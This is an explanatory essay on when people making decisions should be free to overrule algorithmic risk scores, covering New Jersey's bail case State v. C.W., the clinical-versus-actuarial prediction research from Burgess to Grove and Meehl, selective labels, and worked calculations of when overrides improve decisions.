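# Human judgement and algorithmic decisions: when people should be free to overrule an algorithm, and when a check should be required

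## What it means to overrule an algorithm

Courts, banks, hospitals and tax offices use algorithms to help decide how to treat people. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a prediction or a recommendation. It can be a points table that a clerk adds up by hand, or a machine-learning model that nobody could work through on paper. In many of these settings a person still makes the final decision and can refuse to follow the algorithm. People have argued for decades about whether the decision-maker should have that freedom. Statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts, so letting experts overrule them can make decisions worse. But a rule uses only the facts that somebody chose to record, and somebody has to answer for the result. Two proposals recur in this debate. One is that a responsible person should keep some choice,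 and the other is that someone should investigate highly uncertain cases before anyone acts on them.

### A bail decision in New Jersey

In January 2017 a judge in Ocean County, New Jersey, had to decide whether a twenty-year-old man facing a serious charge, called C.W. in the court records, should wait for his trial in jail or at home. Under a new bail law that had taken effect that month, judges see the result of a points table, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), before they decide. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps American courts adopt the tool, explains the scoring. The table gives points for nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The totals convert to two scales from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing a court date and one for the chance of a new arrest. A separate total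 determines whether the defendant gets a "violence flag".

The defendant in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017) scored 1 for missing court, the best possible score, and 2 for new criminal activity, and received no flag. Yet the one-page report listing these scores also included the words "Release Not Recommended", according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, which later reviewed the case.

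A score is not yet a recommendation, which can explain the apparent contradiction. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that the PSA by itself recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials write a separate policy that turns scores into recommended outcomes, and New Jersey's policy also took the charge into account. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that a person with no criminal history will score very low even on a first-degree violent charge, so many places tell judges to consider stricter conditions for certain charges whatever the score. C.W.'s lawyers argued that his type of charge automatically produced the recommendation to detain. The appeal judges could not establish whether that was true, and neither the prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew.

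The trial judge released C.W. on strict conditions, including home detention with electronic monitoring. This was an override, a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, and the permission to make one is called discretion.

The judge also had C.W.'s juvenile record, which the PSA ignores. It showed a serious adjudication, two violations of probation and a three-year order of confinement. Even his perfect score for court attendance was weak evidence, because he had little chance to miss a hearing while he was confined. Relevant facts that the person has but that are missing from the algorithm's inputs are called private information, even if other people know them, as both lawyers did here.

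The juvenile record and the recommendation both weighed against release, but the judge ordered release, citing the low scores. He overruled the recommendation while relying on the scores behind it, so "the judge overruled the algorithm" is only half right. The Appellate Division did not order detention, but it sent the case back, partly because he had not explained in writing why he departed from the recommendation and had addressed the juvenile record too briefly.

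*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, represents the algorithm's prediction as *f*(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as *g*(X, U, ε). U is information available only to the judge, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε is noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The case for discretion is that it lets the judge use U, but it also exposes the decision to ε and to the possibility that *g* handles the same facts differently from one day to the next. A judge cannot easily use U while excluding ε, which is why *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on college advising, calls discretion a double-edged sword.

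### Four arrangements

Institutions can give the person making the final decision more or less freedom to depart from an algorithm's output. At one extreme, the output is only advice. Utah's courts also use the PSA, and their *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* says that judges need not follow the PSA's recommendation, which is one source of information among others.

In New Jersey, the recommendation is a default that a judge can override by giving written reasons. *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2020), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires a court that departs from the recommendation when setting the terms of release to explain why in the release document. The Appellate Division read the law to mean that a judge must consider the recommendation but need not follow it. The judge may treat a recommendation to detain as sufficient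 evidence for detention, but the defendant does not have the burden of disproving it. The default is fairly weak because a judge who departs from it only has to explain why. Other places could require more, such as a supervisor's consent or a reason from a closed list. APPR advises courts to limit the situations in which judges depart from the presumed release level, because departures may otherwise become the norm.

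In a third arrangement, the algorithm decides most cases alone and a person must examine some of them. Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessment since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the system, explains that software flags returns that look risky and the responsible official must check them by hand. Sending a case to a person in this way is a referral, and a review that must happen before the decision takes effect is a required check. German law also requires a full review of a random sample of returns and lets officials select further cases themselves. The random sample matters because flags will tend to catch the kinds of problems their designers expected and may miss others.

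Full automation means that nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, though the person affected may be able to object afterwards. A German tax return is handled this way if it raises no flag and neither the random draw nor an official selects it, so a system of automatic decisions with required checks is a mixture of full automation and human review. Full automation shifts human choice to the people who picked the inputs and set the cut-offs.

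Discretion allows a person to change an algorithm's result, while a required check obliges a person to examine it. The two are easy to confuse, but one can exist without the other. A judge with complete discretion may glance at the score and sign, while an official who must examine every flagged file may have almost no power to change the outcome.

### Two errors

In any arrangement that involves a person, that person may override a correct recommendation or accept a wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such errors, calls the first under-reliance and the second over-reliance. It also warns against measuring reliance by agreement alone. To see why, suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two judges each accept 80 and override 20. The first judge overrides exactly the 20 wrong ones and gets every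 case right. The second overrides 20 correct ones, accepts all the wrong ones, and gets 60 right.

Each error may reflect a broader tendency. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the available alternative, and automation bias is the tendency to accept an algorithm's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A single mistake proves neither. A judge who rejects a sound recommendation because of a credible report that later turns out to be false has made an error, but not out of aversion. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the algorithm was wrong. If it recommends release based on a 10% risk that the defendant will disappear, and he does, the estimate may still have been correct.

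Whether it is worse to reject a correct recommendation or accept an incorrect one depends on what happens after the person overrules the algorithm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is clearly worse for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, while one who accepts an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right where the fallback is safe. The argument applies poorly to a bail court, where a judge who rejects a correct recommendation to release keeps someone in jail who would have come back for trial.

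### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose everyone agrees that a defendant has a 35% chance of missing court or committing a crime if released. Deciding what to do with him still requires a judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability of failure after release, *a* the harm of releasing someone who fails, and *b* the harm of detaining someone who would not have failed. The expected harm of release is *p* × *a*, and the expected harm of detention is (1 − *p*) × *b*. Detention does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If needless detention is four times as bad as a failed release, it is 80%, and if a failed release is four times as bad, it is 20%. On the same forecast, our defendant goes home under the first two valuations and to jail under the third, so two judges could agree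 on the facts and still disagree about whether to release him.

The form of the calculation is also debatable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a version that counts the harm of the decision as well as the outcome, since detention is a burden whether or not the person would have offended. If detention does harm *b* in every case, the threshold rises to *b* / *a*, which is 25% in the last example instead of 20%. The law may also settle part of the question in advance. New Jersey requires "clear and convincing evidence" before most detentions, and the Appellate Division presumed that the drafters chose a high standard so that only a limited group would stay in jail.

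People make value judgements before an algorithm produces any score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that deciding to predict at all, choosing an outcome and choosing a measure of accuracy are already normative choices. The PSA's scale for new criminal activity, for example, predicts arrests. A released defendant whom the police arrest by mistake therefore counts as a failure, and one who commits an undetected crime counts as a success.

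Debates about algorithms often treat three questions as one: who predicts better, who should decide, and who should answer for the result. An algorithm might forecast missed court dates better than any judge, but a legislature could still reserve the decision for judges because it involves weighing liberty against safety. An agency could also automate a decision and still make a named official answer for the errors. Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool may outperform judges when it works alone but fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

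Of those involved in C.W.'s case, only the trial judge had to give reasons. A private foundation had developed the PSA, New Jersey's judiciary had approved the policy that turned scores into recommendations, and a pretrial services office had delivered the report, which did not explain how the recommendation came about.

### Calibration and selective labels

The question of who predicts better is harder to settle than it sounds, even though it seems to be the one of those three that data can answer. Two ideas help explain the difficulty.

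An algorithm is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 released defendants a 10% risk, about ten of them should fail. Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated score can still be wrong for some people within the group. Suppose ten of the 100 have a serious juvenile record, which the algorithm does not count, and four of those ten fail, along with six of the other 90. The 10% forecast is right for the whole group, but far too low for the ten and somewhat too high for everyone else. A judge who can see the juvenile records has a good reason to depart from the score for those ten people, even though the algorithm is calibrated.

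A tool that is calibrated in one place may also be miscalibrated in another. Where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time on average. APPR warns that a court adopting the tool will not know its own success rate for this group until it has collected local results.

Those results have a gap because of selective labels, which are outcomes that people can observe only for some decisions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company on small loans. The company could learn whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application.

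In a hypothetical example, a loan officer reviews 100 applications and approves 60, and six of those borrowers default, a rate of 10%. An algorithm later run on the same files would have approved 50 of those 60, plus 20 applicants the officer refused, for a total of 70. The records show what happened to all 60 of the officer's borrowers. Three of the ten the algorithm would have refused defaulted, as did three of the 50 it would have approved. But nobody knows whether the 20 applicants approved only by the algorithm would have repaid. The algorithm's default rate would be about 4% (3 in 70) if they all repaid and about 33% (23 in 70) if none did, so the records cannot show whether it would have done better than the officer.

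Assuming that the 20 would have behaved like approved borrowers with similar files works only if the officer had no further reasons for refusing them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges' release decisions probably depend on private information, so two defendants who look alike on paper may differ in the respect that led a judge to jail one of them. In some cases there is nobody to compare with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that the law may make certain people ineligible for bail, in which case no one like them is released. The private information that could justify an override therefore also makes it hard to tell whether overrides help.

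The gap also hides one kind of error more than the other. D'Amour notes that in lending, the visible mistakes are loans that go bad, which mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones hurt applicants who would have repaid. The same imbalance exists in bail decisions. If a judge overrules a recommendation to detain someone and that person doesn't turn up for trial, the failure is recorded, but if a judge overrules a recommendation to release someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up.

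## Comparisons of human and statistical prediction

Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, using nearly the same design throughout. For each case in a set, they collect one prediction from an expert and one from a formula, then count how often each method is right. They call the expert's method "clinical", even in fields outside medicine such as parole, and the formula's method "mechanical" or "actuarial".

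The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the debate, separated the facts about a case from the way someone combines them. Even a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is hostile can be one of those facts, entered into a formula as a number. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways to combine the facts. One is to use an explicit procedure, such as an equation or a table, which gives the same answer whoever runs it. The other is for someone to reach a conclusion in their head. Meehl also kept to questions with a short list of possible answers. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions,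 so Meehl's result doesn't cover a doctor diagnosing a puzzling patient.

### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of appeared in 1928. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist working with the Illinois parole board, collected 21 facts about each of 3,000 men released from three prisons, including age, type of offence and work history. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains the scoring. A man got one point for each category he belonged to whose members had violated parole less often than average, and nothing otherwise. Burgess then added up the points. Schuessler reprints the resulting table, which covers 1,000 of the men:

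| Points | Men | Violated parole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists, two of them by Recht's account, had also sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The first psychiatrist was right in 85% of predictions that a man would keep his parole and 30% of predictions that he would violate it. For the second, the figures were 80% and 51%. For Burgess's score, with ten points as the pass mark, they were 86% and 51%. The score also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could leave hard cases undecided.

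The score's two percentages follow from the table. Of the 603 men with ten points or more, about 520 kept their parole, and of the 397 with fewer, about 202 violated it. That makes roughly 722 correct predictions in 1,000. But only about 285 of the men violated parole, so somebody who predicted success for everyone would have been right 715 times, and it was evidently not very hard to predict better than a psychiatrist.

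With a lower pass mark, so that the score predicts failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, the number of errors falls from 285 to about 243, or by 15%. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan later made this kind of calculation for 22 published parole tables and found an average reduction of 16%. Most men had scores near the middle, where the violation rate was close to average, so the tables added little to predictions about them. The score was much better at identifying the men at the extremes. One of the 68 men with the highest scores violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with the lowest.

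Some details of this famous study are uncertain. Grove and Meehl count three psychiatrists, who they say were slightly better than the score at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure. They also say that experts picked the favourable factors in advance, which would make the comparison a clean test. On Schuessler's description, however, Burgess set the points from the outcomes of the same men, which gave the score an advantage that the psychiatrists lacked. That advantage was probably small, because there were so many men and the scoring was so crude. The study also has the selective-labels problem, because every man in the data had been on parole and nobody could check either method on the prisoners whom the board had kept inside.

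### From Meehl's twenty studies to the meta-analyses

Later studies gave the experts more information. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, a student's aptitude score and high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Grove and Meehl report that the counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

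A 1941 study by Phyllis Wittman showed a much larger gap. She built a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock, and compared it with the forecasts that psychiatric staff made at a conference before treatment. Grove and Meehl give the results for 343 patients in five outcome groups. With the groups weighted by size, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the staff for about 45%. Many of the items the scale added up were themselves psychiatric impressions, and rather vague ones, so clinicians had supplied much of its data.

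Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 such comparisons. The statistical method matched or beat the experts in all of them, after later critics corrected one study that Meehl had scored as a win for the clinicians. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, an article in *Science*. A main example was Lewis Goldberg's study of 861 psychiatric patients, in which 29 judges used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis. A simple rule that added and subtracted scores on five of the test's scales was right 70% of the time. The judges averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

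William Grove and colleagues then searched for every comparison in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behaviour, and found 136 usable studies. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula clearly won in 64, the formula and the experts were about equal in 64, and the experts clearly won in 8. Recht's percentages for the full version, published in 2000, are 46%, 48% and just under 6%, so one study seems to have moved from a win for the formula to a tie, which doesn't change the conclusion.

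The definition of a tie matters more, since ties make up nearly half the total. Recht puts the cut-off at about five percentage points of accuracy. Grove and Meehl use a wider margin in their own example, where a clear win is something like 60% against 50%. By that standard, a formula that was right 58% of the time against an expert's 50% would count as a tie. Grove and Meehl also mention the view that ties should count for the formula because it is usually cheaper. That is reasonable for a clinic choosing between the two, but less so for a court, which has to employ a judge anyway.

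Meehl had a stake in his own thesis, but the rules of the comparison favoured the experts. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. The reviewers excluded studies in which experts could skip difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all. They had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance combined with the experts' extra information. They concede that someone who favours informal judgement could interpret the same eight as a few settings where it does work better.

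A second meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), covered only mental health practitioners, with 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its strictest sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were on average 13% more accurate than practitioners. According to Recht's breakdown, the formula was more accurate in 52% of the 48, the clinician in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. The two reviews searched much of the same literature, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first. The size of the advantage also varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available, so the 13% average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

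### Why crude formulas do well

Burgess gave every factor the same weight. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that doing so reduces accuracy only a little. If somebody has chosen sensible factors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, a formula with equal weights usually predicts better than an expert does.

Changing the weights barely changes the order in which a formula ranks people. Suppose two factors, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the ideal formula counts the first twice as heavily as the second. Scores from that formula have a correlation of 0.98 with a plain sum of the two factors. If the factors are unrelated, the correlation is still 0.95. Real parole data show much the same pattern. Schuessler describes a study of 1,192 Minnesota cases in which George Vold found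 a correlation of 0.92 between weighted and unweighted scores. Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce, because they don't have to be estimated and so aren't affected by chance patterns in a small sample.

Grove and Meehl report that formulas with statistically chosen weights gave the best results in their collection of studies, and that unweighted sums did less well.

Experts also lose accuracy through inconsistency. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "noise" for this problem in *Noise* (2021), using it to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Judges differ from one another because some are harsher or because they weigh the same facts differently. A single judge may also treat the same file differently on Monday and on Friday. For repeated judgements of one quantity, the average squared error equals the square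 of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the spread around that average), so noise adds error even when judges are right on average.

The accuracy a judge loses through inconsistency is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose her settled opinion of defendants would have a correlation of 0.50 with how they behave, but her opinion on any given day varies at random, so that her ratings of the same files on two occasions have a correlation of only 0.64. This variation multiplies her accuracy by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. Her actual ratings therefore have a correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, a fifth lower than if her opinion did not vary.

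Researchers can test this by bootstrapping, which means fitting a formula to an expert's past predictions and then using the formula in the expert's place. The formula contains no knowledge that the expert lacked, so if it does better, consistency is the likely explanation. A meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found evidence that the technique works, and the evidence was stronger after they corrected for measurement error. But bootstrapping can't remove bias. A formula copied from a judge who is too harsh on young defendants will be too harsh on all of them.

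### Machine learning and bail

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would miss court if released. In one simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances.

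Their main contribution to method was a partial solution to the problem of selective labels. It relies on the fact that some judges release more people than others, and that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ten that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, so the researchers can compare failures in the two groups without guessing how anybody in jail would have behaved.

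This comparison can show whom the algorithm would jail among people a judge released, but not what would happen if it released someone whom every judge had jailed. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using what they see in court. The headline figures needed a stronger assumption because they came from a simulation of the whole caseload. The simulation estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, even though the judges had information that wasn't in those records.

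The study is dated because its data ended in 2013, before New York changed its bail laws, and its method, which combines many small decision trees, is now a standard tool. The simulation also replaced the judge with the algorithm, and no judge received its predictions.

### Objections to the comparisons

One complaint is that the experts in these studies were weak or worked in artificial conditions. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, raises the possibility that experiments don't reflect the natural conditions of clinical judgement. People are often good at solving problems in the form in which they usually meet them, and psychiatrists don't usually meet patients as a stack of test profiles. This seems a fair worry about Goldberg's judges, but it applies less to Sarbin's counsellors, who interviewed their own students, or Wittman's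 psychiatrists, who made forecasts for patients in their own hospital. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the experts' results either. The people in Grove's collection ranged from complete novices to medical specialists, and experience and training made almost no difference to how well they did against the formula.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably come from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who orders a scan on slight suspicion will miss fewer diseases and raise more false alarms than a stricter rule, without being any better or worse at telling sick people from healthy ones. Which is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is, as in the bail calculation earlier. A simple count of correct predictions treats the two mistakes as equally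 bad, so it can make the doctor or the rule look more accurate when they differ only in their thresholds.

In most of Grove's studies the experts had information that the formula lacked, but it didn't help them enough. The evidence therefore mostly contradicts another objection, that these contests give both sides the same data and so leave out experts' supposed strength, noticing what the formula misses. Schuessler describes an unusually direct test. In the 1930s Ferris Laune asked inmates of an Illinois prison for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. These raters had lived alongside the men and presumably knew plenty that was missing from the files. When Ohlin and Richard Lawrence checked the outcomes of 110 of the men years later, the hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than predicting the most common outcome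 for everyone. The raters also agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.62, so noise may have hidden some of what they knew.

Still, these are averages over whole caseloads. Private information could be useless in most cases but decisive in a few, as when a man who always goes to the cinema on Fridays has just broken his leg (Meehl's own example). Those few cases would hardly change the average. Recht goes further and argues that once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, statistics wins almost by definition.

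Formulas also go out of date, and critics have good evidence of this. In 1938 Illinois sociologists produced a new parole table from 9,000 cases. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men released in 1939 and 1940 and found that violation rates had fallen at every score, on average by about 13%. A board that trusted the table would have thought the men more dangerous than they were. Barkev Sanders had found a worse problem with federal prisoners. His table showed a steady progression of risk for people released in the year to June 1934, but the pattern was erratic for those released in the following six months, so even the ranking was unreliable. Ohlin's remedy was to update the table annually, using violations in the first year of parole to estimate the five-year total. Recht notes that medical risk scores, by contrast, may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within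 years.

An expert's experience can also become outdated, and none of these checks tested how well psychiatrists would have judged the same later prisoners. I doubt they would all have noticed the fall in violations.

 They might equally have gone on predicting from the men they remembered.

### What the design leaves out

All of these studies compare a person's predictions with a formula's. In the courts and offices where people argue about discretion, the person usually sees the formula's answer and may change it. The result of that arrangement can't be inferred from the separate scores of the person and the formula.

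The accuracy rates of a formula and an expert working separately do not show whether letting the expert overrule the formula would improve decisions. If the formula is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the expert in 62, as in Goldberg's study, they might disagree about 18 cases, with the formula right in 13 and the expert in 5. An expert who overruled the formula in all 18 would make 62 correct decisions, the same as without the formula. An expert who overruled it only in those 5 would make 75, more than either alone.

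The difference depends on whether experts can tell which disagreements they are right about. Meehl advised checking how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different or that they feel surer than usual. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between their confidence and their accuracy. That is higher than earlier writers had assumed, but confidence still accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

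## Theory: when an override improves decisions

Whether experts can tell when to overrule an algorithm depends on what information they have that the algorithm lacks. The simplest case to analyse is an expert with no extra information. Recht uses this case to explain why formulas did so well in the studies Meehl collected, and his derivation also helps to show how an override could improve a decision.

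### Why averages favour the formula

Recht takes a set of *N* cases. Each has recorded data *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if some event happens (a defendant misses court, say) and 0 if it doesn't. Someone makes a prediction *p* for each case. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), fixed in advance, gives the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The predictor's result is the average penalty:

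average penalty = (1/*N*) × the sum of *S*(*p*, *y*) over all cases

The next step is to put cases with identical data into the same group. Under Meehl's rules the predictor has only the recorded data to go on, so every member of a group gets the same prediction. If a fraction *q* of the group has the outcome 1, the group's average penalty is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The average penalty for the whole set is the sum of these group penalties, each multiplied by the group's share of the cases. The prediction for one group does not affect the penalty in another, so the average is lowest when each group's penalty is as low as possible. The only fact about a group in the expression for its penalty is its outcome rate, *q*, so the best prediction for the group depends only on *q*, whatever the scoring function.

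If the penalty is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no answer and 0 for a right one, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common in the group. For probability forecasts, a popular choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², which is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*. If *q* is the outcome rate in the group, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* = *q*, so the best forecast is the outcome rate.

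Suppose ten defendants have identical records and three of them miss court. A forecast of 30% for all ten has an average penalty of 0.21. If a judge arbitrarily gives five of them 10% and the other five 50%, her forecasts also average 30%, but her inconsistency raises the expected penalty by 0.04, to 0.25.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines the best procedure. He uses it to argue that statistics wins almost by definition.

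That is a little too strong, because nobody knows *q* until the outcomes are in. A formula has to estimate it from earlier cases, and may do so badly. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow about two million different records, but he had only 3,000 men. Almost every group would have been empty, so he had to pool groups by adding up points. Recht lists other sources of error, such as missing data. His derivation shows that the best possible predictor with these data is statistical, but not that the points table in a particular courthouse comes close to it. An expert with a good feel for the rates could in principle come closer. The comparisons, not the derivation, established that experts seldom do.

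A more radical response is to reject averages altogether. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life makes it certain whether he will. Grove and Meehl answer this kind of objection by imagining a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once. He can choose a six-chamber revolver with one live round or one with five. Either revolver will kill him or not, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. This reply works as long as he can't see into the chambers, since looking would tell him more than the odds do.

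### The broken leg

Meehl's broken-leg example shows how an override can improve a decision. An actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows he has broken his leg will cut the forecast to nearly zero. The term "broken-leg case" has since come to mean any case with a rare, decisive fact that the algorithm does not record.

A person who overrules the table because of the broken leg is splitting one of Recht's groups into two. A few of the Fridays that looked identical in the records have a very different outcome rate, and the person's finer grouping separates them from the rest. If Glotz stays at home, the override reduces the squared error for that Friday from 0.81 to about zero. But if only one Friday in 1,000 is like this, the average squared error falls only from about 0.091 to 0.090.

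Grove and Meehl accept that rarity is no reason to ignore such facts. A wrong guess matters to the patient even if his case is unusual, and there may be many different rare facts. If there are 50, each independently present in one case out of 500, nearly one case in ten will have at least one.

They doubt whether the facts that lead clinicians and parole boards to overrule a formula are like a broken leg. In Glotz's case, the fact and its consequence are both almost certain, because anyone can see that he is in a cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast doesn't go out to the cinema. In most predictions about behaviour, people are unsure of both.

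These two uncertainties multiply. Suppose a formula gives a prisoner a 20% chance of violating parole, and a board member hears that he has fallen out with the family he was going to live with. Rumours like this are true 70% of the time, and men who have lost their home violate parole 60% of the time. If the rumour is false, the chance stays at 20%. The overall chance of a violation is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. The rumour is probably true and more than doubles the risk, but if the board member now predicts a violation, she still has a 52% chance of being wrong.

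When clinicians claimed to have spotted an exception, Meehl again replied that one should check how often such claims prove right. These claims are predictions too, and if a clinician's record in those cases is worse than the statistical table's, people should ignore his claims. Meehl did not deny that clinicians notice things that statistical methods miss, but he thought the feeling of having noticed something was not enough to justify overruling the table.

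### The override condition

When a person overrules the algorithm on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overrides improve decisions when more than half of them are right, and make decisions worse when fewer than half are. The record Meehl asked for would show what share were right.

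Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, and an official overrules it in 100 of them. If she picks those cases at random, she corrects about 20 errors and spoils about 80 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 740. If the algorithm was wrong in 60 of the 100 cases, she corrects 60 and spoils 40, and the number rises to 820. Her overrides improve the total only if the algorithm was wrong in more than 50 of the cases she overruled.

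To break even, she has to find errors at two and a half times the rate of someone picking cases at random. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time, she would need five times the random rate, and at 95% she would need ten times. An official who was good at catching a crude score's mistakes could therefore do harm if she keeps the same habits after her office buys a better one.

The algorithm's error rate also limits how often anyone should override it. In the example, the algorithm makes only 200 mistakes, so an official who overrules it more than 400 times must be wrong in most of those cases, even if she catches every mistake. A manager who knows an algorithm's error rate can therefore tell, without checking individual overrides, that people are overriding it too often if their override rate is more than twice the error rate.

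Grove and Meehl reason from experts' overall record back to their overrides. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often. So if experts were right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would have the better overall record. The meta-analyses found that they usually don't, and Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' broken-leg overrides tend to be mistaken. This doesn't quite follow, partly because many of the studies ended in near ties, and in an exact tie each side is right in half the disagreements.

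Experts may disagree with a formula because they have noticed something unusual about a case, or because they weigh the ordinary facts differently or inconsistently. For example, an expert might disagree with a formula in 100 cases, where either she or the formula is right each time, but not both. In 20 cases she has spotted an unusual fact, and she is right in 15. In the other 80 she has only weighed the recorded facts in her own way, and she is right in 25. Following the formula every time would produce 40 errors, while overruling it every time would produce 60. Overruling it only in the 20 unusual cases would produce 30. If someone persuaded her to stop claiming exceptions but she still weighed the recorded facts in her own way, there would be 70 errors, 10 more than if she overruled the formula every time.

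If research confirmed this, Grove and Meehl would advise teaching experts that they generally do worse than the equation, and letting them overrule it in clear broken-leg cases, with a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve decisions.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The pass mark moves away from one half when one mistake is more serious than the other. In the bail calculation, *a* was the harm of releasing someone who fails and *b* the harm of detaining someone who would not have failed. A judge who detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing prevents harm *a* if she is right and causes harm *b* if she is wrong. Her overrides do good on balance only if the share that are right exceeds a pass mark of *b* / (*a* + *b*). For overrides from detention to release, the pass mark is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

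If needless detention is four times as bad as a failed release, overrides towards detention must be right more than 80% of the time to reduce harm overall, while overrides towards release need to be right only more than 20% of the time. Suppose a judge detains 100 people against the algorithm's advice and is right about 60 of them. She increases the number of correct decisions by 20, but if a failed release counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 60 units and causes 160. Another judge who releases 100 people against advice and is right about only 30 reduces the number of correct decisions by 40, but prevents 120 units of harm and causes 70.

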